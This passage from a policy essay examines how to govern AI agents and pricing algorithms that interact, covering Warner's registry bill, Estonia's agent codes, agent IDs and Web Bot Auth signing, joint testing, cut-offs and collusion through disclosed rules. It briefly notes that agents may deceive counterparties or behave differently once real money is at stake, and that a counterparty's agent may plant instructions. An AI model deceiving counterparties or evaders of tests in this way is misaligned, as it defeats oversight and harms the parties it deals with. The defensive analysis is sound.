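- The registration rules do not specify who may read the registry. By contrast, the draft explicitly requires the FTC to publish platforms' security standards and their reports on agents they have refused.

CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* describes a list of software providers that people could use to choose an agent. A bookseller on Amazon could not use the list to find out how many of the day's visitors were agents, or whether those agents all used the same model.

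Amazon itself could learn much more, because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology would have to identify or develop ways for platforms to check an agent's identity and whether its provider is registered. Platforms could refuse agents from unregistered providers and agents that repeatedly facilitate fraud. They could also set reasonable limits on requests and charge for any above those limits. Such limits and charges might have discouraged the agents in Anthropic's queue experiment, and they would work even if the platform knew nothing about the agents' goals.

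A provider could lose its registration if its agents broke their duties, which include protecting users' data and following users' instructions. Registration would therefore work like a licence for the special interface. The draft also requires agents to keep real-time records of their actions. Those records go to the user, so a company on the other side of a failed transaction would have no automatic right to see them.

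The biggest gap may be agents that never use the interface. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as that user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* showed that websites already struggle to recognise these agents. The registry would not change that. An agent's provider might prefer the browser if the official interface came with fees and limits.

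Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the government could enforce the duties with current technology. Logs can record what an agent did but cannot reliably record why. When several agents interact, investigators may also be unable to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. Goodman thinks legal requirements could push companies to develop better tools if government agencies have the capacity to insist on them.

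Goodman also worries about who would keep the registry. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, which makes the FTC more political. A government could then pressure a provider by threatening its registration. Independent certification bodies would help only partly, because the FTC decides which of them to recognise.

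A second bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, calls for national standards to identify, monitor and shut down dangerous agents inside government and company networks. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it in the House of Representatives in September, as reported in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026). Such standards could help an organisation find agents on its own computers, but not those its systems meet elsewhere.

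### Estonia's agent code

In June 2026, Estonia's government announced a plan to identify the person behind an agent, which it said would let people and companies automate work without giving an agent access to all their data (Euronews, *Estonia creates AI ‘ID codes’ to govern autonomous agents*, 2026).

The idea builds on the personal code that every Estonian resident has. Ilves explains in *Built for Delegation* (2026) that state registers, banks and pharmacies all use this code to identify people. It also lets people give one another limited powers. For example, an accountant can file a company's taxes under her own name, and the tax office's system can identify her and check what she may do and when her authority ends. If the company's AI agent uses the owner's login, the system can identify only the owner.

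In the design Ilves describes, a person could request a second code for their machines, probably starting with a 9 so that anyone could recognise it. The code would be in a separate register and linked to its owner. Someone might run dozens of agents and replace them often, and all of them could act under the same code, so it would not identify a particular agent.

This would answer the question of who runs the agent, one of the three that make up opacity of the environment. A shop could learn that a machine was acting for a particular customer, but not which model it used or how it would negotiate. If two agents with the same code placed conflicting orders, the shop would know whom to contact but might not be able to tell the agents apart.

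The government has since narrowed the plan. It first wanted to let both people and companies register agents, with several allowed per person. By October the plan allowed only individuals to take part, with one agent each, as Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026) reports. Authorities could use the register to check who an agent was acting for. The government would assess how this worked before deciding what to do next. The first version would leave out many of the unfamiliar agents that a business meets, since most of them will probably belong to other companies or to foreigners.

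Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and potentially dangerous, and advised ministries not to approve it. No ministry had approved it by the deadline, and only the State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, did approve it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, argued that registration does not make an agent secure. The agent would also need to prove its identity and sign documents as securely as an Estonian ID card allows. Giving broad powers to agents with weaker protection would make the whole system less secure. Ilves's description of the personal code supports this objection. He compares the code to an address, not a lock, because it is not secret and knowing it gives no access to anything. The same would be true of an agent's code, so any program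 could quote a code that belonged to another unless the service could check.

Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, replied that the codes would not give agents identities of their own and would help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. Her reply addresses the newspaper headlines about legal rights for bots, but not Ansper's point about authentication. A bank that can't verify a code can't safely use it to tell a customer from the customer's agent or a thief's agent.

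Estonia's cabinet approved a bill on 12 November 2026 that would amend the Public Information Act to let people register an agent code, according to Teige (2026) in *Estonia's Code for AI*. The bill still needs parliament's approval. Registration would be voluntary, so an agent without a code could simply belong to someone who had not requested one.

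## Would registers, identifiers or automatic cut-offs reduce the harm?

Chiodo and Müller propose a register of important systems, licences for developers and deployers, and automatic cut-offs as remedies for algorithmic collisions. They do not expect any one remedy to be enough, but suggest that a series of partial fixes could come close to solving the problem.

A register would record what each system is, who controls it, where it runs and how it behaves. Nobody could list every algorithm, so owners would only have to register systems above some threshold of scale, impact or risk. Small firms could look up the large systems around them without registering their own.

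Licences could apply to companies, their directors or individual programmers. Applicants would have to pass a test on safe development, and an authority could withdraw the licence after serious harm, as it can with a driving licence. Chiodo and Müller see no strong reason to limit licences to high-risk fields, because they expect a licence to cost little and to reach people whose small systems no regulator would notice. This argument has become weaker since May 2025, because a shopkeeper can now ask a coding agent for a repricing script. A licence for everybody who creates an algorithm would therefore apply to many people who don't think of themselves as programmers. Licensing the companies that sell or host pricing software would be more practical, although it would miss home-made scripts.

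A cut-off would slow or stop a system whose behaviour suddenly changes, such as a car that starts to swerve sharply. Chiodo and Müller want the cut-off to be automatic because people react too slowly. If the two booksellers' programs had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day, they would have raised the price of a $20 book above $2 million in under five seconds.

### Seventy per cent of systems, 91% of pairs

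Chiodo and Müller support their proposals with a calculation. Suppose somebody has dealt with a share *r* of all systems, and any two systems are equally likely to meet. The chance that neither of them is covered is (1 − *r*)², so the share of pairs with at least one covered system is

1 − (1 − *r*)²

Chiodo and Müller conclude that dealing with 70% of systems would deal with 91% of collisions. By the same calculation, dealing with half of systems would deal with 75% of collisions, and dealing with 10% would deal with 19%.

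The conclusion holds only for a remedy that works when just one of the two systems has it. If both must take part, the remedy covers *r*² of pairs, which is 49% when *r* is 70% and only 1% when *r* is 10%.

| Remedy | Who has to take part | Pairs reached if 70% of systems are covered |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut-off | Either owner | 91% |
| Licence that makes developers build in limits | Either developer | 91% |
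| Register, when one owner looks up the other | One owner registers, the other looks | 91% at most |
| Register, when an official looks for dangerous pairs | Both owners | 49% |
| Agent identifier | One agent presents it, the other side can check it | 49%, if the same 70% do both |
| Joint testing | Both owners | 49% |

A cut-off in one system can end a loop that depends on that system. Either bookseller could have stopped the price rise alone. But limiting one system does much less when many compete for the same resource. If one agent in Anthropic's queue experiment had limited itself to one request a second, the others would have continued to flood the queue, and that agent would probably have lost its place. Only the queue's operator could have solved the problem, by limiting every agent.

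The calculation also assumes that systems meet at random, but small booksellers may compete mostly with other small booksellers, all below the registration threshold. Suppose that covered and uncovered systems each have half their encounters with their own kind and the other half at random. Covering 70% of systems would then reach about 81% of encounters with a one-sided remedy, compared with 91% if all meetings were random, and about 60% with a two-sided remedy, compared with 49%.

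A threshold based on size could cover more encounters than the formula suggests. If the largest 10% of systems do half of all the business, and systems meet others in proportion to the business they do, then covering those systems would reach 75% of encounters instead of 19%.

Counting a pair as "dealt with" assumes that the remedy always works. If 70% of systems had a cut-off but each one failed half the time, 58% of pairs would be protected. These figures also count pairs rather than harm, and a few unprotected pairs might cause most of the damage.

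### Identifying an agent at the moment of contact

A deployer can consult a register before an encounter, but the register does not show which system has just sent a request. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) proposed giving an ID to each *instance* of an AI system, which is roughly a single chat session. They focused on instances because two sessions with the same product can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions. The ID would combine a unique string with other information, such as test results, earlier incidents or the name of the company running the system.

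Anyone can copy a plain label, so the 2024 proposal requires protection against three attacks: altering an ID on its way to the recipient, forging an ID in another company's name, and attaching a genuine ID to the wrong agent. Different parties could also see different details. For example, a shop might learn which company runs an agent, while only the authorities could learn who its user is. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) adds that other agents may also need to see identifiers in order for these to reveal risks that arise between agents.

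*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes what else an ID system for agents would need. *Identity binding* links an agent to a person or company, much as a number plate links a car to its owner without displaying the owner's name. *Certification* checks claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. *Agent channels* give agents a separate entrance to a service, which the service could close during an incident without shutting out human customers. The paper also notes that an ID is useful only if other parties can recognise it, whereas a tool for undoing an agent's mistakes helps even the first company that installs it.

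The most developed version so far is a method of signing web requests called Web Bot Auth. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe how it works:

1. An agent's provider publishes a public key at a web address.
2. The agent signs each request with the matching private key and includes the address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.
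4. If the signature is valid, the website can recognise, limit or block requests from that address.

A stranger can't produce a valid signature without the private key, but someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it on the same website until the signature expires. Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google, recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has been developing their text since September 2026, but it is still a draft.

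Companies started signing their agents' requests before the standard for doing so was finished. At the end of 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that signed its requests. Google announced in May 2026 that some of its agents were starting to sign theirs. However, according to Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*, only some requests are signed, and websites should also keep checking IP addresses and user-agent strings. According to Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory*, Amazon's service for running agents signs requests by default, and Cloudflare, Vercel and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, can check signatures. Lumar still calls the method niche on the open web. The security company CHEQ reports that Shopify allows more requests from agents that sign, which gives their owners a reason to identify them.

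Signing could also make access fairer. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that when websites treat agents differently from people, they mostly refuse them access, and that a few intermediaries enforce these refusals for many sites. Small operators and researchers could use a signature to prove who they are instead of owning a block of IP addresses, which is expensive.

Payment companies have their own systems for identifying agents. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the shop and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase for the cardholder. Elsewhere there is little common practice. In August, the US intelligence official Doug Cossa said that the government had no unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026)).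 *AI Identity* (2026), an April review of standards, found none that covered the whole process of giving an agent authority and later taking it away. Flanagan's *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026) describes how identifying agents was still a recurring problem at the IETF's San Francisco meeting.

Several groups are also building shared directories where agents can find one another. An IETF draft from June 2026, cited in *terms.txt* (2026), proposes a registry of agents that sign their requests, with a card describing each agent. Reid and colleagues mention MIT's Project NANDA, which plans to combine directories run by many institutions and add ratings such as accuracy and number of incidents. But those ratings would come from other agents, which could inflate or poison them. No widely trusted body yet issues credentials to agents the way Let's Encrypt issues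 free security certificates to websites. Without a central issuer, it's hard to tell everyone that a credential is no longer valid. Issuers can make credentials expire quickly, but this works badly for agents that run for months.

### What a verified name leaves unknown

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who operates an agent, whether it is harmless, or whether anyone authorised its request. Similarly, Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, compares an identity check to learning who is at the door, which doesn't tell you whether to open it.

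An agent's version can also stay hidden, because the provider can replace the underlying model and keep signing from the same web address. Adding a version number helps, but *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes version numbers and fingerprints of a model's weights as partial identifiers, because every agent from the same release shares them. Those agents may still have different instructions, memories and tools.

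A signature also doesn't reveal an agent's goals. One customer may send an agent to buy a single concert ticket, while a reseller uses an agent from the same provider to buy two hundred. Both requests can carry valid signatures from the same address. In the Hanabi experiments, agents benefited from a description of how their partner played, which is much more informative than a provider's name.

Certificates could supply some of these details if the certifier does its job. The 2025 paper by Chan and colleagues cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A 2009 study found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. This may be because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek certification.

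One owner can also pose as many owners. Web Bot Auth does not stop an agent from abandoning one web address and starting again at another, because its designers intended it for honest operators who want websites to recognise them. In a directory with ratings, somebody with 50 identities could have each one recommend the other 49, producing 2,450 favourable reviews. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Similarly, if the duty to register began at 1,000 price changes a day, an owner could avoid it by splitting 5,000 changes equally among six accounts.

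Reid and colleagues suggest tying every agent to a verified person or company, so that a ratings system can discount reviews with a common source. This would also help a shop realise that ten apparent customers are one buyer. But it would reduce anonymity, which whistleblowers and other vulnerable people may need, and attackers could use stolen records of agents' activity to choose valuable targets. A trusted intermediary could hold the names and release them only for good reason, much as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

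### Testing systems together

Somebody has to run two systems together to find out how they behave together. Reid and colleagues call the lack of such tests the joint evaluation gap, which no company can close without its competitors' agents. They propose that companies sharing a setting agree to compulsory joint tests. The venue operator could provide a realistic test environment and record what happens. Each company's agent would need to pursue that company's actual goals, because bargaining tricks and collusion may never appear among agents with the same goal.

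A developer who doesn't know the future counterparties can still test against a varied set of imitations. If an agent completes 300 encounters with randomly chosen counterparties without a collision, the developer can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below about 1%. An agent with 100,000 encounters a day could still have nearly 1,000 collisions daily. Lowering the limit to one in a million would require about 3 million encounters without a collision, which would cost $300,000 at ten cents each.

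Even this calculation is valid only if the imitations are a fair sample of the real counterparties. If a tenth of the real ones are of a kind nobody thought to imitate, the test provides no evidence about encounters with them. The sample also goes out of date. Reid and colleagues imagine a booking agent that passes its tests alongside a handful of similar agents. Six months later, it competes for scarce reservations with dozens of agents, many of which have changed their strategies.

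Joint tests have another problem when owners have reason to hide something. A single instance of deception in a test is enough to show that an agent can deceive a counterparty, but the absence of deception doesn't show that it can't, since the agent may behave differently once real money is at stake.

Joint testing seems most promising where all the owners want the same outcome, as when driverless cars meet in a narrow street. In a market, sharing the results could be harmful because each seller would learn how its rivals respond to a price cut. The market's operator could instead run the tests itself and tell each seller only about dangerous faults.

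### Limits that need no knowledge of other systems

A deployer can limit many losses without identifying anyone. Price bounds stop a program from charging absurdly high or low prices, a rate limit restricts how often it acts, and a loss limit stops it once it has lost a set amount. For AI agents, Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on the number of actions, total spending and use of each tool, but acknowledge that suitable thresholds are hard to choose.

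Another recommendation is to treat every counterparty as untrusted. The deployer's software checks the authority behind each request, and the agent treats any link or instruction from the other side as text to read, not as a command. This would stop a supplier's agent from getting a buyer's agent to use an unapproved payment service, but it would not prevent accidental errors, such as two agents misreading each other's dates.

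Different loops need different limits. If two sellers each charge 0.9983 times the other's price, their prices fall by only 0.34% a round. A limit on sudden changes would never stop this, but a price floor at the seller's purchase cost would. A program that places thousands of orders at a normal price never reaches a price limit, so only a limit on quantity or spending would stop it.

Venue operators can apply limits to everyone. Reid and colleagues suggest slowing activity first and pausing it only if that fails, or requiring a short delay between a decision and the transaction, which gives people and other systems time to react. But no operator can stop a problem that spreads across several platforms. Reid and colleagues found no standards body organising a stop across platforms, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone's business.

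An automatic cut-off can also cause a collision, because it is an algorithm that may react to the same signals as others. The data centres that disconnected from Virginia's grid together in 2024 were following a protective rule, and so were the funds that sold after losses in August 2007. If a hundred funds all sell when they have lost 5%, the first few sales may push prices low enough to trigger the rest.

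The danger of an automatic cut-off depends largely on what the system does when it reaches its limit. A repricing program can keep its last sensible price without disturbing anyone else. But a fund that sells its shares, or a data centre that disconnects from the grid, greatly changes the market or grid it shares with others. These systems need different thresholds or random delays so that they don't all act at once. Someone has to coordinate those settings, so even a cut-off sometimes requires knowing what other owners have installed.

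### What a false alarm costs

Chiodo and Müller suggest that a cut-off of $1 million of trades a minute could have saved Knight Capital. But Knight handled roughly a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time, so a firm-wide limit at that level would have stopped its ordinary business almost continuously. A workable limit would have had to apply to something that is normally close to zero, such as the value of shares bought beyond what customers had ordered.

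A smaller example shows how an owner could choose a limit. Suppose an online shop has 10,000 books, reprices each one daily, and has one runaway loop a year like the one between profnath and bordeebook. Its software holds a book's price and alerts an employee whenever the price exceeds some multiple of its usual level. Assume that ordinary events, such as a rival selling out, also push a book above 1.25 times its usual price once in 2,000 daily checks, above twice the usual price once in 50,000, and above five times once in a million. Each false alarm costs $10 in staff time and lost sales.

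| Limit, as a multiple of the usual price | False alarms a year | Cost a year | When the limit stops the loop | Price of a $50 book by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 1,825 | $18,250 | Round 1 | $63 |
| 2 | 73 | $730 | Round 3 | $102 |
| 5 | About 4 | About $37 | Round 7 | $264 |

A runaway price might cost the shop $100 in missed sales. The strictest limit is not worth using, since it costs $18,250 a year to save $100. The loosest is probably worthwhile, and it stops the loop only six days later than the strictest. Because the price grows by the same percentage each round, doubling the limit allows only about three more rounds, and it may prevent nearly all the false alarms.

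A trading firm would choose differently. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, so a false alarm costing $100,000 would have been cheaper than waiting one more minute. The false alarm rates above are invented, but an owner can estimate the rates for its own system by counting how often each limit would have stopped it over the past year.

Automatic cut-offs work for sudden runaways but not for slow changes. If sellers' prices drift from the competitive $3.33 to the cartel's $5 over a year, they rise by about 3% a month. A limit on month-to-month changes would not be triggered by increases that small.

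### Trade secrets, gaming and small firms

Companies object that registers would expose their trade secrets. A regulator can meet much of this objection by showing different facts to different people. In *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires*, published in The Regulatory Review, data scientist Eli Talbert distinguishes *audit transparency*, which gives regulators access to a system, from *operational transparency*, which shows its criteria to the people it evaluates. Approved researchers could also examine sensitive details in a secure setting, as they already do with confidential US census data. Companies have an incentive to call embarrassing facts trade secrets, so a regulator should decide which claims are justified.

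Talbert is mainly concerned that people will game an algorithm once they know its criteria. When people learned how credit scores and search rankings worked, businesses appeared that raised a customer's score or ranking without making the customer more creditworthy or the web page more useful. Talbert considers it risky to publish an algorithm's criteria when people have both a strong incentive and the skill to exploit the algorithm, and what it measures differs from what its owner wants.

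In markets, rivals can often exploit published rules. Suppose a shop announces that it will match any competitor's price down to $9. A rival could advertise one copy of a $15 book at $9, wait for the shop to match it, and buy the shop's whole stock of the book. A rival could also trigger a published cut-off on purpose, so Reid and colleagues advise venue operators to keep cut-off thresholds secret from participants. That advice suits a market better than a power grid, where nobody gains by abusing what data centres tell the grid operator about how many voltage dips their backup systems tolerate.

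Stale entries are harder to avoid. Suppose owners change their systems at random, every 90 days on average, but update their register entries once a year. At any moment, only about 24% of the entries would describe a system's behaviour accurately, and both entries would be accurate for only about 6% of pairs of systems. The register could instead hold facts that change slowly, such as the owner, a contact person and who can switch the system off. Each system could then provide its current version when it meets another.

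Compulsory registration could also burden small firms. Chiodo and Müller point out that a threshold based on scale would put most of this burden on established companies. But small systems can collide too. The two booksellers' programs would probably have fallen below any threshold, and neither would have looked risky to an official. Having every seller set a maximum price would cost far less than making every seller register. A marketplace could build that limit into its own software, so small sellers would have nothing to install.

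### When visible pricing rules help rivals collude

Publicly disclosing pricing algorithms in a register could raise prices even if every entry is accurate. Chiodo and Müller's register would describe how each system behaves, including how a pricing program responds to competitors. Two theoretical papers show how rivals could use such information to keep prices high.

In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. Take the two identical sellers from the earlier demand example, who each earn $22.22 at the competitive price of $3.33 and $25 at the cartel price of $5. Each could submit this program:

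*If the other program is identical to this one, charge $5. Otherwise, charge $3.33.*

Both would then charge $5. If one seller submitted a different program to undercut the other, the rival's program would charge $3.33 and the undercutting seller could earn no more than $22.22, so neither gains by changing its program. Cartel members normally need repeated contact so that they can punish a price cut later. Here the sellers can collude even if they meet only once, because each program can detect a planned price cut in the other's code.

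An extra space would break an exact match, and two programmers working separately are very unlikely to write identical code by accident. But sellers who rent the same repricing software may already be running identical code.

Bruno Salcedo's *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion* (2015) is closer to a real market. In its model, two firms each commit to a pricing algorithm for some time. Occasionally a firm discovers its rival's algorithm and can replace its own. Salcedo proves that, under certain conditions, the firms' joint profits end up close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

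The same two sellers can illustrate a simplified version of the mechanism. Suppose the first adopts a rule to match the second's price up to $5. The second seller reads the rule and knows that if it charges *p*, the first will charge *p* too. Its sales will then be 10 − 2*p* + *p*, or 10 − *p*, and its revenue *p*(10 − *p*) is highest at $5. It therefore raises its price to $5 out of self-interest, without any agreement. It would be more hesitant if the first seller could suddenly drop to $3.75, because its revenue would then fall from $25 to $18.75. The first seller therefore has to be committed to its rule for some time, as the firms in Salcedo's model are.

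A badly designed register could show rivals a system's rule through a public entry and, by requiring 30 days' notice of any change, assure them that the rule would stay in force.

There is evidence that well-meant disclosure can have this effect, though it concerns prices, not algorithms. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that individual firms actually charged for ready-mixed concrete, hoping to increase competition. Svend Albæk, Peter Møllgaard and Per Overgaard found in *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination? A Concrete Case* (1997) that average prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. They concluded that neither a business upturn nor a shortage of capacity explained much of the increase.

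Secrecy does not reliably protect customers either. The German petrol stations' margins rose even though no register published their pricing rules, because each station could watch its competitors' prices. Disclosing the rules may add little danger where prices are already public and change often. Disclosure is more dangerous in markets with a few sellers who cannot easily work out one another's rules.

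Disclosing the rules only to regulators would prevent rivals from reading them in the way Tennenholtz and Salcedo describe. It could still help prevent collisions. An official with both booksellers' rules could spot the loop and tell each seller to set a maximum price without revealing the other's rule. The official would have to act before the programs started trading or while they were still repricing slowly, because no official could step in within five seconds.

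A register would not end collusion. Programs could still learn from public prices that undercutting doesn't pay, and a software supplier that serves several competitors already has all their rules. Talbert also warns that access to algorithms is useful only if the regulator has people who can interpret what it receives.

Reid and colleagues suggest that a marketplace could automatically suspend sellers who raise prices together. But prices also rise together when wholesale costs go up, so this could punish honest sellers. A regulator with access to the programs could tell these cases apart with the simulated tests that Clark and Ershov suggest, as long as it held costs constant.
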